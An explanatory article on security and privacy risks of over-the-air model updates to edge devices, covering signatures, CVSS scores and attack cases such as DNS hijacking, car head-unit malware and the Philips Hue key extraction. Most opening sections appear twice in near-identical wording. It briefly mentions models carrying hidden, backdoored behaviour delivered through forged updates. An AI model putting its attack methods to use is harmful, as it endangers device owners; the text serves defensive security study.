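# Security and privacy risks of over-the-air updates to machine-learning models on edge devices

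## What an over-the-air model update is, and why it widens the attack surface

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software that a manufacturer sends to a device over a network. Phones, cars, cameras and industrial sensors all receive software this way. Many of these products now also run machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples. A device that runs a model where the data are collected, instead of in a data centre, is called an edge device. Its manufacturer can replace the model over the same link that carries other updates. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025), a survey that covers machine learning on very small devices, describes OTA delivery as common.

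An update channel also gives attackers a possible way into the device. It adds to the attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can try to interfere with a system. The channel is an unusual point of attack because its purpose is to let someone remotely change what the device runs.

### One update, from server to sensor

Some battery-powered sensors listen for one spoken word and switch on a larger machine when they detect it. Engineers call this keyword spotting. *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (Rajapakse, Karunanayake and Ahmed, 2022) gives the activation of Apple's Siri and Google's Assistant as familiar examples.

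The update begins on a server, where the maker retrains the model, perhaps because the first version misses the keyword in noisy kitchens. Training adjusts numbers called weights. The model multiplies sound data by these weights and adds up the results to produce a score for "keyword present". A model file contains little more than the weights and a description of the order of the calculations.

The new model is usually too big for the sensor, so the maker shrinks it. One method removes weights that contribute little. Another, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32, which can cut the size to a quarter. The maker then converts the result into an array in the C programming language, a list of numbers that a compiler can build into the sensor's program. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running such systems in practice, points out that this work must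 be repeated many times after a single retraining, because devices with different chips need different versions. The maker then has to test and approve each version.

In the process described in *OTA-TinyML* (Sudharsan, Breslin and colleagues, 2022), the maker signs the finished file and attaches details such as the version (the standard format puts these in a manifest). It groups devices by hardware and installed software, then releases the update in phases, partly because simultaneous requests from a very large fleet would overwhelm the server. Each sensor either receives the file without requesting it or checks for it periodically.

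When the file arrives, the sensor writes it to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The maker has divided this memory into slots. One holds the bootloader, the small program that runs first at power-on, and the rest are for firmware, the device's built-in software. The sensor checks the file's hash and signature (both explained below), confirms that the version is not an older one, and restarts. On chips with secure boot, the hardware checks the software again before running it. The model then runs sound from the microphone through its new weights and produces its first inference, a score on live data.

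If the new software fails to start, the sensor should go back to the old version. Sudharsan and colleagues count an update as successful when the device boots the new image and reconnects to its service. That is a sensible test for a broken file, but it would not catch a model that starts normally and no longer recognises the word, or recognises a different one.

### Whole images, model files, layers and deltas

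The update most likely replaced all the software on the sensor in this example, not only its model. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on machine learning in microcontrollers, explains that devices this small often have no full operating system. The application, system software and model form a single file, called a firmware image, and the maker has to replace the whole file to change any part of it. The compiler has fixed the model's weights at particular addresses inside the program, and the device has no file system to store a separate model file or loader to read it into memory.

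Memory is the underlying constraint. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a keyword-spotting model that needs 216 KB of a device's 320 KB of working memory and 687 KB of its 1 MB of flash. Two complete images, each containing that model, would need more than 1.3 MB of flash, so a maker who wants the device to keep its old version as a fallback must add a memory chip or shrink the model.

On somewhat larger devices, the maker can replace just the model file. Sudharsan and colleagues built a system in which a microcontroller downloads a model from a web server over HTTPS (the encrypted protocol ordinary websites use), stores it, then loads and runs it. They tested it with six types of model, four types of memory and seven circuit boards. Before that, they write, developers typically installed a new model by connecting a programming tool to the device.

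An update can also replace a single layer of a neural network, one of the successive stages in which the network computes. RIOT-ML, a toolkit built on a small open-source operating system, supports this. Huckelberry and colleagues note that it requires more code on the device, which leaves more places for a flaw. Secure partial updating was still a research subject in 2025, when *Microcontroller Software Continuous Deployment* (Fort, Forraz and colleagues) proposed a scheme for the same operating system.

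A delta update carries only the differences from the installed version, which saves radio time and battery. It works only if the device holds the exact version the maker used to compute those differences. The article *TinyMLDelta Brings Safe, Lightweight Updates to Edge AI* describes one such tool, with which the device rejects a patch if the new model needs too much memory or operations that the firmware lacks. The device also keeps two slots so that a power cut during an update does no lasting harm. These precautions guard against accidents, but the article lists signing, the defence against forged patches, among planned additions.

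What an attacker gains from an update channel depends on what the channel can replace. A forged firmware image gives control of the whole device, including the radio. If the device accepts only model files and reads them without error, a forged model file changes the model's outputs but not the rest of the program.

### Checksums, hashes, signatures and encryption

A device must be able to verify who sent an update (authenticity) and that nobody has altered it since (integrity), and outsiders should not be able to read it (confidentiality). Device makers have four basic tools for this, and some of the weakest designs come from confusing one tool with another.

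A checksum is a short value computed from a file. The sender transmits it with the file, and the receiver computes it again. A mismatch shows that the file has been damaged, for example by radio interference or a bad memory cell. A checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker who alters the file can easily compute a matching one.

A cryptographic hash is also a short value computed from a file, but finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. A sensor that already has the correct hash can detect any change to the file. This protection fails if the hash is sent with the file, because an attacker can replace both.

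A digital signature closes this gap. The maker computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. The sensor holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If the check succeeds, whoever holds the secret key approved exactly this file. The signature therefore verifies both authenticity and integrity, even if the file travels over an open network or sits on an untrusted server.

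A signature does not keep the model secret, so the maker encrypts the file to ensure that only devices with the right key can turn it back into a usable model. Encryption does not replace a signature, because if every sensor in a product line holds the same decryption key, anyone who extracts it from one sensor can usually encrypt a file of their own that all of them can decrypt.

A sensor with a few hundred kilobytes of memory has room for most of these protections. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a compact implementation of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, that takes less than 1 KB of code. They put the whole RIOT-ML update system, including network software, signature checking and cryptographic libraries, at about 55 KB. The keyword-spotting device above has a little over 300 KB of flash left after its model is installed. Huckelberry and colleagues are more doubtful about TLS, the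 protocol that secures HTTPS connections, because one widely used version for small devices needs 45 to 300 KB plus buffers. Sudharsan and colleagues did fetch models over HTTPS on their boards, so whether TLS is practical depends on the hardware.

*CROSSCON*, a white paper from an EU-funded security project (Crispo, Roveri and colleagues, 2024), stresses that a signature gives no guarantee about how an update changes the device's behaviour, and that updates often bundle code from several suppliers. The lack of a guarantee matters even more for models, because a reviewer can read source code, at least in principle, but nobody can tell what a model will do by looking through a few hundred thousand weights.

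### Is a device safer with an update channel?

In *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (2021), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, describes an update mechanism as a fundamental requirement for fixing vulnerabilities. A device that can't be updated over the air keeps the flaws it shipped with unless someone updates it by cable or the manufacturer recalls it. Its model also stays the same while voices, rooms and background noise change around it.

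The figure usually used to support this case is an average firmware age of 19.2 months across 1,061,284 devices. Crispo and colleagues give it in their April 2024 paper, but it comes from Ebbers (2023), *A Large-Scale Analysis of IoT Firmware Version Distribution in the Wild*, a journal article first published online in 2022. Ebbers took data from Censys, a search engine for machines reachable from the public internet. He identified each device's firmware version from the source code of its web page and compared it with the newest version the manufacturer offered.

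Only 2.45% of the devices ran the newest firmware version. I think this number is more telling than the average age, though it gets less attention. The other 97% or so lacked a newer version that their makers had already published. Devices were evidently out of date partly because new firmware wasn't reaching them, which is the problem automatic OTA delivery addresses.

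## What an over-the-air model update is, and why it widens the attack surface

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software that a manufacturer sends to a device over a network. Phones, cars, cameras and industrial sensors all receive software this way. Many of these products now also run machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples. Edge devices run these models where the data is collected, rather than in a data centre. The manufacturer can replace the model over the same link that carries other updates. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025), a survey covering machine learning on very small devices, describes OTA delivery as common.

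A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can try to interfere with it. An update channel adds an unusual point because its purpose is to let someone remotely change what the device runs.

### One update, from server to sensor

A battery-powered sensor can listen for one spoken word and switch on a larger machine when it detects that word, a task called keyword spotting. Rajapakse, Karunanayake and Ahmed (2022) give the activation of Apple's Siri and Google's Assistant as familiar examples in *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge*.

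To create the update, the maker retrains the model on a server, perhaps because the first version misses the keyword in noisy kitchens. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers the model multiplies incoming sound data by before adding up the results to get a score for "keyword present". A model file holds little more than these weights and a description of the order of the calculations.

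The new model is usually too big for the sensor, so the maker shrinks it. One method removes weights that contribute little. Another, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32, which can cut the size to a quarter. The maker then converts the result into an array in the programming language C, a long list of numbers that a compiler can build into the sensor's program. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running such systems in practice, points out that this work has to be repeated many times for a single retraining, since devices with different chips need different versions. The maker then has many files to test and approve.

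*OTA-TinyML* (Sudharsan, Breslin and colleagues, 2022) describes the remaining steps. The maker signs the finished file and attaches details such as the version, which the standard format stores in a manifest. It groups devices by hardware and installed software, then releases the update in phases, partly because a very large fleet requesting the file at once would overwhelm the server. Each sensor either receives the file without requesting it or checks for it periodically.

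When the file arrives, the sensor writes it to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The maker has divided this memory into slots. One holds the bootloader, the small program that runs first at power-on, and the rest are for firmware, the device's built-in software. The sensor checks the file's hash and signature (both explained below), confirms that the version is not an older one, and restarts. On chips with secure boot, the device checks the software again before running it. Sound from the microphone then passes through the new weights, and the model produces its first inference, a score on live data.

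If the new software fails to start, the sensor should go back to the old version. Sudharsan and colleagues count an update as successful when the device boots the new image and reconnects to its service. That is a sensible test for a broken file, but it would not catch a model that starts normally and no longer recognises the word, or recognises a different one.

### Whole images, model files, layers and deltas

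The sensor in this example most likely received a whole new firmware image, not just a new model. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *TinyML Security*, a survey of attacks on machine learning in microcontrollers, that devices this small often have no full operating system. The application, system software and model form a single file, the firmware image, and the maker has to replace the whole file to change any part of it. The compiler has fixed the model's weights in place inside the program, and without a file system or a loader, the device can't store or load a separate model file.

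Memory is also tight. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a keyword-spotting model that needs 216 KB of working memory and 687 KB of flash, on a device with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash. To keep the old version as a fallback, the sensor would have to store two complete images, each containing the model, which would take more than 1.3 MB of flash. The maker would have to add a memory chip or shrink the model.

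On somewhat better-equipped devices, the maker can replace the model file alone. Sudharsan and colleagues built a system in which a microcontroller fetches a model from a web server over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, then stores, loads and runs it. They tested it with six types of model, four types of memory and seven circuit boards. They write that the conventional way to put a new model on such a device was to connect a programming tool to it.

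An update can also replace only part of a model. A neural network computes in successive stages, called layers, and RIOT-ML, a toolkit built on a small open-source operating system, lets a developer update a single layer. Huckelberry and colleagues note that this requires more code on the device, which creates more places for a flaw. Partial updating was still a research subject when Fort, Forraz and colleagues (2025) proposed a secure scheme for the same operating system in *Microcontroller Software Continuous Deployment*.

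A delta update carries only the differences from the installed version, which saves radio time and battery. It works only if the device holds exactly the version from which the maker computed those differences. *TinyMLDelta Brings Safe, Lightweight Updates to Edge AI* describes one such tool. The device rejects a patch if the new model needs too much memory or uses operations that the firmware lacks, and it keeps two slots so that a power cut during an update does no lasting harm. These precautions guard against accidents, while the article lists signing, the defence against forged patches, as a planned addition.

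What an attacker can gain through the update channel also depends on what the channel can replace. A malicious firmware image gives the attacker control of the whole device, including the radio. If the device accepts only model files and parses them safely, a malicious file can change the model's outputs but not the rest of the program.

### Checksums, hashes, signatures and encryption

A device must be able to verify who sent an update (authenticity) and that nobody has altered it since (integrity), and outsiders should not be able to read it (confidentiality). The tools that provide these three protections are easy to confuse.

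A checksum is a short value computed from a file. The sender transmits it with the file, the receiver computes it again, and a mismatch shows that radio interference or a bad memory cell has damaged the data. A checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker who alters the file can quickly compute a matching checksum.

A cryptographic hash is also a short value computed from a file, but finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. If the sensor already has the correct hash, it can detect any change to the file. But if the hash arrives with the file and is not authenticated, an attacker can replace both.

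A digital signature solves this problem. The maker computes the hash of the file and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. The sensor holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If the check succeeds, whoever holds the secret key approved exactly this file. The signature therefore establishes both authenticity and integrity, even if the file crosses an open network or sits on an untrusted server.

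A signature does not hide the contents of the file, though. To do that, the maker encrypts the file so that only devices with the right key can recover the model. Encryption does not replace the signature, because if every sensor in a product line shares one encryption key, anyone who extracts it from a single sensor can prepare a file that all the others will decrypt.

Most of this can fit on a sensor with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a compact implementation of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, that takes less than 1 KB of code. They put RIOT-ML's secure update code, including network software and cryptographic libraries, at about 55 KB. The keyword-spotting device above has a little over 300 KB of flash left after its model is installed. They are more doubtful about TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS connections, because a leading version for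 small devices needs 45 to 300 KB plus buffers. Sudharsan and colleagues did fetch models over HTTPS on their boards, so whether TLS is practical depends on the hardware.

Crispo, Roveri and colleagues (2024) stress in *CROSSCON*, a white paper from an EU-funded security project, that a signature does not guarantee how an update will change the device's behaviour, and that updates often bundle code from several suppliers. The problem is greater for models, because a reviewer can in principle read source code, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading several hundred thousand weights.

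### Is a device safer with an update channel?

*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (2021), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes an update mechanism as a fundamental requirement for fixing vulnerabilities. A device without one keeps the flaws it shipped with unless someone connects to it by cable in person or the maker recalls it. Its model also stays the same while the voices, rooms and background noise around it change.

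An often-cited average firmware age is 19.2 months, measured across 1,061,284 devices. Crispo and colleagues give this figure in their April 2024 paper, but it comes from *A Large-Scale Analysis of IoT Firmware Version Distribution in the Wild* (Ebbers, 2023). Ebbers, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, took data from Censys, a search engine for machines reachable from the public internet. Ebbers identified firmware versions from the source code of the devices' web interfaces and compared them with the newest version each manufacturer offered.

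Only 2.45% of the devices ran the newest version, which is probably the more informative figure. For nearly all the rest, the maker had already published newer firmware that the device did not have. The problem was getting new firmware onto devices as well as writing it, and automatic OTA delivery addresses the first part.

The sample would not include a keyword sensor behind a home router, and Ebbers dated firmware in general, whether or not it contained a model. Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* reports later work by the same researcher on a much larger set of 175 million devices. In that set, the average firmware age at the end of 2021 was 930 days (roughly 31 months) in the EU and 689 days (roughly 23 months) in Germany. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, but both point to firmware well over a year old.

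An over-the-air update channel can remotely rewrite every device in a fleet, so a single weakness in it puts them all at risk, whereas an attacker who reprograms sensors by hand alters only one per visit. Sometimes the same weakness also affects other makers' fleets. *AoT Attack on Things* (2023) examined 23 popular connected devices and the ready-made software kits their update functions relied on, and found dangerous flaws in six popular kits. A search of Google's app store then found 61 popular devices and 1,356 companion apps that depended on those kits. The paper calls these products potentially insecure because a maker can add its own protection.

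Unintentional errors can also reach devices through the same channel. Ebbers asks who is liable when an automatic update goes wrong, and gives the example of portable heart monitors, where a faulty update could be fatal.

The argument for an update channel seems clearly stronger for a camera or router that is online anyway, provided that the device verifies what it installs. Such a device has plenty of other software that strangers can reach and that will need repairs. The decision is harder for the keyword sensor. Huckelberry and colleagues observe that the smallest devices offer almost no services to attack remotely, so their communication links and update mechanism are the most likely remote ways in. On a device like that, a badly built update channel may be most of the attack surface.

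### Who the attackers are

The most obvious attacker sits on the network between maker and device, reading update files or swapping them in transit. The traffic's exposure depends on the link. Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols*, measured servers that communicate with connected devices through two messaging protocols, MQTT and XMPP, and found that 99.84% used insecure transport, without TLS. To save memory, Sudharsan and colleagues recommend sending updates through the MQTT connection that a sensor already has open, provided that it uses TLS. The measurement covers servers of all kinds, so it does not give the share of updates that travel unprotected, but it does suggest that many makers do not use TLS.

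An attacker can also buy a device, open it and read its memory through connectors that the factory left active. Huckelberry and colleagues cite researchers who extracted firmware this way from products by Amazon, Google, Samsung and others. This gives the attacker the model, and if the device contains a secret shared with other devices, the attacker may be able to use it against them too. For example, TinyMLDelta's planned signing method, AES-CMAC, uses the same secret key to create and check the proof of origin. Every device must therefore store a key that can approve updates, and if the maker gives all devices the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one can forge updates for all of them. Signatures that use a public and a secret key avoid this problem.

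An intruder or a dishonest employee inside the maker's systems can alter the model before the maker signs it, or use the signing key, without breaking any cryptography. Sudharsan and colleagues also warn about outside companies that manage devices on a maker's behalf, since their systems have privileged access to very large fleets.

The maker can also be a risk. Sudharsan and colleagues present it as an advantage that manufacturers can "remotely repurpose their globally deployed devices", but a buyer may disagree. The maker could send a model that detects a hundred words to a sensor sold to detect one, and the update would pass every check because the maker had signed it. Signatures protect the maker's control over the device, and only consent and outside oversight can limit how the maker uses that control.

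### How severe the risk is

Huckelberry and colleagues tried to quantify the danger using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale from 0 to 10 maintained by FIRST, an association of security response teams. They classed scores of 7.0 or more as high and scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

| Attack | Attacker's position | What suffers seriously | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False model update | Same network | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | 7.5 |
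| Altering messages in transit | Same network | Confidentiality, integrity | 7.5 |
| Eavesdropping | Same network | Confidentiality | 6.5 |
| Writing to memory by cable | Holds the device | Integrity, availability | 6.1 |
| Disturbing the chip, e.g. its voltage | Holds the device | Integrity, availability | 5.7 |
| Reading memory by cable | Holds the device | Confidentiality | 4.6 |
| Inferring secrets from power use or radio emissions | Holds the device | Confidentiality | 4.2 |
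| Misleading inputs; hidden behaviour in the model | Holds the device | Integrity | 4.2 |
| Copying the model; reconstructing its training data | Holds the device | Confidentiality | 4.2 |

Two things lift the false update above the physical and model attacks, which run from 4.2 to 6.1. For attacks of this sort, which need no password and no action by the user, the CVSS formula reduces to

score = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44ⁿ) + 8.22 × reach × ease × 0.85 × 0.85, rounded up to one decimal.

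Here n is the number of properties that are seriously harmed, with the others unharmed. Reach is 0.20 for an attacker who must hold the device and 0.62 for one on the same network. Ease is 0.44 for a difficult attack and 0.77 for a simple one. A false update is difficult to carry out and harms all three properties, so it scores 5.87 + 1.62, rounded up to 7.5. Hidden behaviour in the model scores 3.60 + 0.52, rounded up to 4.2. About two-thirds of the gap comes from the wider damage, and one-third from the attacker not needing to hold the device.

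The table gives altering messages in transit a score of 7.5, but the same formula yields 6.8 from the inputs that Huckelberry and colleagues list. If those inputs are right, the false update is the only one of the eleven attacks to score high.

Those inputs are judgements, and some could easily have been different. The paper models the update attack on a real research system that sent files unencrypted and checked them only with a checksum, without verifying the sender, so the score may not apply to a device that verifies signatures. The paper also assumes that attacks on the model itself require physical access. If a model with hidden behaviour arrives over the network instead, the score for that attack rises from 4.2 to 5.3. If an attacker could send false updates from anywhere on the internet, not just from the same network, the update attack's score would rise from 7.5 to 8.1.

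A CVSS base score describes the vulnerability itself, not the number of devices affected. A flawed update mechanism therefore gets the same score of 7.5 whether it is in a single prototype or a million deployed sensors.

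## How false updates reach devices

Minerva, the research system behind the 7.5 score for false model updates, delivers new firmware images to small devices over a network. It comes from a 2024 Berkeley thesis by S. G. Patil on machine learning for edge devices. Minerva is vulnerable because a device running it never checks who sent an update. Attackers can also swap an update in transit or take control of the maker's update service, and both are much easier when the device doesn't check the sender.

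### No check of the sender

As Huckelberry and colleagues describe it, Minerva relies only on checksums, so an attacker who is on the device's network and knows the update format can send their own file.

A checksum doesn't stop a false update, because an attacker can compute a matching checksum for it. Suppose an update consists of four bytes, 12, 200, 7 and 90, and the checksum is the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. The sum is 309, so the checksum is 53, which the sender transmits after the data. If radio noise turns the 7 into 39, the sensor computes 85 instead of 53 and discards the file.

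If an attacker changes the 7 to 107, the sum becomes 409 and the remainder becomes 153. The attacker then replaces the 53 with 153. The sensor repeats the calculation, gets 153 and installs the file. Instead of changing the checksum, the attacker could also lower the 200 to 100, which brings the sum back to 309.

Real systems use longer checksums. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in four billion times instead of once in 256, but an attacker can compute it just as easily. Unlike a signature, a checksum involves no secret. The device has to do the calculation, so the method is in its firmware and usually in a public standard too.

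Huckelberry and colleagues reason from Minerva's design that a false update image could send everything a device records to the attacker's server, replace the model with one that suits the attacker, or leave the device unusable. They do not report carrying out the attack.

Commercial products have similar gaps. The *AoT* study searched 37,783 apps and linked 1,356 companion apps, about 3.6% of the total, to vulnerable update kits. Continella reports in *Automated Black-box Security Testing of Smart Embedded Devices* that 1,347 of these were open to an attacker installing modified firmware. The other 96% of apps may also be vulnerable, since the search covered only six kits.

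A device can also accept a false update because its check doesn't work. Wu, Wang and colleagues report in *Your Firmware Has Arrived* that many firmware-update flaws come from incomplete or incorrect verification, and that existing methods of firmware analysis are not suited to finding them.

### Interception on the network

To fetch an update, a device usually looks up the name of the maker's server in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, to get its numerical address. Anyone who controls the DNS response can send the device to a different server.

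*Chinese PlushDaemon group compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (ESET, 2025) describes EdgeStepper, a program that the espionage group PlushDaemon plants on routers and similar equipment. EdgeStepper forwards every DNS query from the network behind it to a server that the attackers control. When a program looks up its update server, the reply contains the address of the attackers' machine, which then instructs the program to download a malicious update (ESET, *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks*). The group has hijacked the updates of several popular Chinese software products, and the security company ESET has recorded victims of its malicious updates since 2019.

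The attackers targeted Windows computers, not edge devices, and ESET mentions no machine-learning models. But a camera behind the same router would send its DNS queries the same way.

HTTPS can defeat an attempt to redirect a device to the attackers' machine, provided that the device checks the server's identity. The server must prove that it holds a secret key belonging to the maker's domain name, which the attackers' machine cannot do. A signature on the update file protects the device even if the redirection succeeds. Neither measure prevents attackers from blocking updates altogether.

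Kolehmainen (2019), in *Security of firmware update mechanisms within SOHO routers*, analysed 12 home and small-office routers and found trivial flaws that an attacker on the network path could exploit. A weak update mechanism is especially bad in a router because an attacker who takes it over can then intercept updates to every device behind it.

Many small sensors do not use ordinary internet connections, and depend on the security of a low-power radio link. Huckelberry and colleagues review three common ones:

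- Bluetooth Low Energy offers encryption and authentication as options, but weaknesses in the way devices pair have left it open to interception through many revisions.
- LoRaWAN, a long-range link, has each device derive its encryption and integrity keys from a key installed in advance. Version 1.1 fixed many well-known attacks, though some may still work when a device runs in the mode that supports older versions.
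- Zigbee encrypts and authenticates message contents but leaves device addresses readable, so an attacker can flood a chosen device with messages until its battery runs out.

With links this uneven, a maker is better off putting the proof of origin in the update file, where it works over any radio.

### Misuse of the maker's own update service

None of this helps much if the false instruction comes from the right server. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* made such a case public in August 2026. Two months earlier, the Russian security company's analysts had noticed an Android app that had no user interface and was not disguised as anything useful. A malicious app normally needs a disguise to persuade someone to install it, so the analysts suspected that this one was reaching devices without their owners' knowledge.

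They traced it to car head units, the dashboard computers that run navigation and music and sometimes control other car functions. Some come with the car and others are added later. Many have a SIM card slot and their own internet connection. The affected units ran firmware from DoFun, a Chinese company, and included a system app called TWCore.

TWCore is legitimate software that collects analytics and updates the unit. It receives messages from a server over MQTT, and each message describes the app files to download and install. If the message's `installNotExists` field is false, TWCore checks whether the app is already on the unit. If the field is true, TWCore skips that check and can install an app that the unit never had.

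A manufacturer could have good reasons to let an updater install new apps, such as adding a navigation app. But this option lets the updater install any app remotely, and it also avoids a protection built into Android. Android accepts a new version of an installed app only if the same developer signed it. A new app has no earlier version to match, so Android accepts any developer's signature.

The analysts found the malware in the folder where TWCore stores its downloads, and in every case they observed, TWCore had installed it. The infection then proceeded in three stages:

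1. TWCore installed JarService, a small app whose only job was to decrypt and start the code hidden inside it.
2. That code, a loader, reported to the attackers' server, received a link, and downloaded and decrypted the next program.
3. The new program contacted the attackers every 90 minutes by default. It sent details such as the unit's model and the name of its Wi-Fi network, and collected commands.

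The program had nine commands, two of them unfinished, but Kaspersky saw the attackers use only one that sends web requests and one that downloads and runs more code. They used the second to install a module called zhima, which turns the unit into a reverse proxy. Other people's internet traffic then appears to come from the car, according to The Record's *Hackers infecting Android car systems to build proxy botnet*. The attackers also used infected units for advertising fraud. According to Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road*, the likely symptoms for the driver are a slower or less stable system and a slower connection.

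The payload was ordinary malware, not a machine-learning model, but TWCore would have installed an app containing a tampered model by the same steps.

#### Which checks were missing

In *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes*, the car-security company VicOne reports that one production version of TWCore did not verify the identity of the server it downloaded from. The app checked each file only against an MD5 hash, which has the same problem as Minerva's checksum if the expected value arrives with the instruction. Messages were unencrypted and commands were unsigned, although a single broadcast could reach the entire fleet. Outside China, TWCore also switched off Android's check on new apps.

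Every copy of TWCore contained the same login details for the message server, so anyone could extract them by taking apart a single copy. The server's access rules would determine whether that login allowed someone to send commands as well as receive them.

Kaspersky does not say how the attackers got into the update channel, but the download addresses it lists suggest that someone was able to place files in the update service's own storage, which a device's login would not normally permit. That person could have been an intruder, an insider or a business partner with upload rights. All three addresses for JarService are on the same domain as the message server, in folders dated November 2024, June 2025 and June 2026. If those are upload dates, the first malicious file was uploaded about 19 months before Kaspersky noticed anything.

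#### Attribution and the maker's response

Kaspersky attributes the operation with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which it links to BADBOX, a large network of hijacked Android devices. A name in the loader's code led the analysts to a malicious app on television boxes, and one component of that app had "moyu" in its name. The attackers' servers also overlapped extensively with the group's known infrastructure, which researchers at Nokia had identified independently at around the same time. The overlap is the stronger evidence, since a programmer can put any name in code.

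BADBOX was known for malware that was already on devices when customers bought them. VicOne notes that HUMAN Security, which investigated the network, had counted more than a million compromised devices by March 2025, including aftermarket car head units. So these were not the first infected head units, and Kaspersky claims only that this is the first documented malware with an infection chain specific to head units.

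Kaspersky notified DoFun, which said the issue had been fixed, according to Kaspersky's press release of 24 August (Kaspersky, 2026). The release does not describe the fix or indicate whether it removes the malware from units that already have it. If the malware remains, its third-stage program can still download new code without TWCore.

### An earlier warning: the Philips Hue lamps

Researchers had shown years before that one secret could expose a whole product line to attack. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues reported on Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate by Zigbee radio. A lamp contains no machine-learning model, but its chip is about as limited as those in small sensors, with 256 KB of flash and 32 KB of working memory.

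Philips had done much more than Minerva's designer to protect its updates. It encrypted each one and added an authentication code that nobody could compute without a secret key. But every lamp of a given model contained the same key, a risk that TinyMLDelta's planned signing method shares. The researchers first suspected a shared key when they impersonated lamps to obtain updates for older models and found that the file did not depend on the lamp's address. They then recovered the key by measuring the chip's power consumption while it processed update files. This took a few days and equipment worth a few hundred dollars.

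The researchers used the key to alter an update, and a lamp accepted it. The harmless change made the official app show the lamp's software version as "IrradiateHue".

Spreading such an update from lamp to lamp required a second flaw. A lamp is supposed to obey a command to reset or join another network only if the sender is within about a metre, but a bug in the chip supplier's software let an ordinary transmitter get around this rule. The researchers took over three lamps in a university building from a car about 50 metres away. They also flew a drone towards an office building where they had installed five lamps. The lamps began to reset when the drone was about 350 metres away. By the time it hovered outside the building, the takeover was complete and the lamps were flashing SOS in Morse code.

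The worm itself never existed. Ronen and colleagues deliberately kept the false update and the long-range takeover apart, and tested each only on their own lamps. They estimated the spread across a city with a formula from percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points link up into one large cluster:

N = 1.128 × A / (π × (D/2)²)

N is the number of randomly placed lamps above which an infection would reach most of the city, A is the city's area, and D is the distance over which one lamp can infect another. For Paris, the researchers used an area of 105 square kilometres and a distance of 100 metres, which gives about 15,000 lamps. They considered it almost certain that the city already had more.

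The result depends heavily on the range, D. Philips engineers told the researchers that it could be less than 30 metres in a dense city, and at 30 metres the formula gives about 168,000 lamps. The paper has no count of the lamps in Paris, so it is hard to share the researchers' confidence. Lamps also cluster in particular buildings, whereas the formula is for lamps scattered at random.

Ronen and colleagues reported their findings to Philips and the chip supplier, Atmel, in July 2016. Philips confirmed the findings and in October 2016 released a first update that cut the takeover range to a metre or less. According to the formula, a chain reaction across Paris at a range of one metre would need about 150 million lamps, so this fix alone would have ended the threat of a city-wide chain reaction through that bug. Ronen and colleagues note that the fix was available over the air, through the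 same kind of channel they had attacked. A real worm could have blocked such a fix, since malicious firmware can refuse all later updates, and the lamps' sealed construction makes repair by cable impractical.

The October update addressed the range but left the shared key in place. The researchers recommended replacing that key with either a separate key for each lamp, which the Zigbee update standard already supported, or public-key signatures, which the standard suggested but did not require.

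### What each attack needed, and what would have stopped it

| Case | Access needed | Devices within reach | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (analysis of the design) | The device's network, plus knowledge of the update format | Devices on that network | A signature on the file |
| PlushDaemon (real attacks) | Control of a router or similar equipment | Computers behind it that run the targeted software | Proof of the server's identity, or a signature on the file |
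| DoFun head units (real attacks) | The ability to send instructions through the update service | Potentially every unit that takes instructions from it | Signatures on instructions and files, with the key kept away from the update server |
| Philips Hue (experiments; spread only modelled) | One lamp to extract the key, then radio range | Lamps of the same model, one neighbourhood at a time | A signature that lamps cannot create; a key per lamp would have stopped the spread |

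The number of infected head units is unknown. Kaspersky says only that several models were affected. DoFun says it serves more than 30 million vehicle owners, but that figure covers all its firmware, apps and cloud services. This route still had by far the largest potential reach of the four, because one broadcast message through TWCore could reach cars anywhere. An attacker using a hijacked router has to take over another router to reach the next network, and a Hue worm would have needed an unbroken chain of neighbouring lamps.

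This is also the case where a signature on the file would have helped least. VicOne found that the same channel could remove apps, replace the home screen and disable another company's SIM card, all without a new file, so it recommends signing the commands as well. Even then, the protection depends on where the secret key is kept. If DoFun's servers had automatically signed every uploaded file, JarService would have arrived with a valid signature.

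## How a device checks a signed update

A signature protects a device only if the device checks it at the right moment and refuses the update when the check fails. The most detailed public design for doing this comes from SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), a working group of the IETF. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the group's manifest, a small signed file that describes an update. CBOR stores structured data compactly, which suits devices with little memory.

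### What the manifest contains

A SUIT manifest lists the parts of the device that the update changes, called components. A component can be the firmware, a settings file or a model. For each one, the manifest contains the hash of the new contents and usually a download address. It also contains a sequence number, which rises with each release, and a list of commands.

The commands come from a short, fixed vocabulary. Some only test a condition, and a failed test normally ends the update. Others change something on the device. For the keyword sensor, the list might run like this:

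1. Check Vendor Identifier: confirm that this maker built the sensor.
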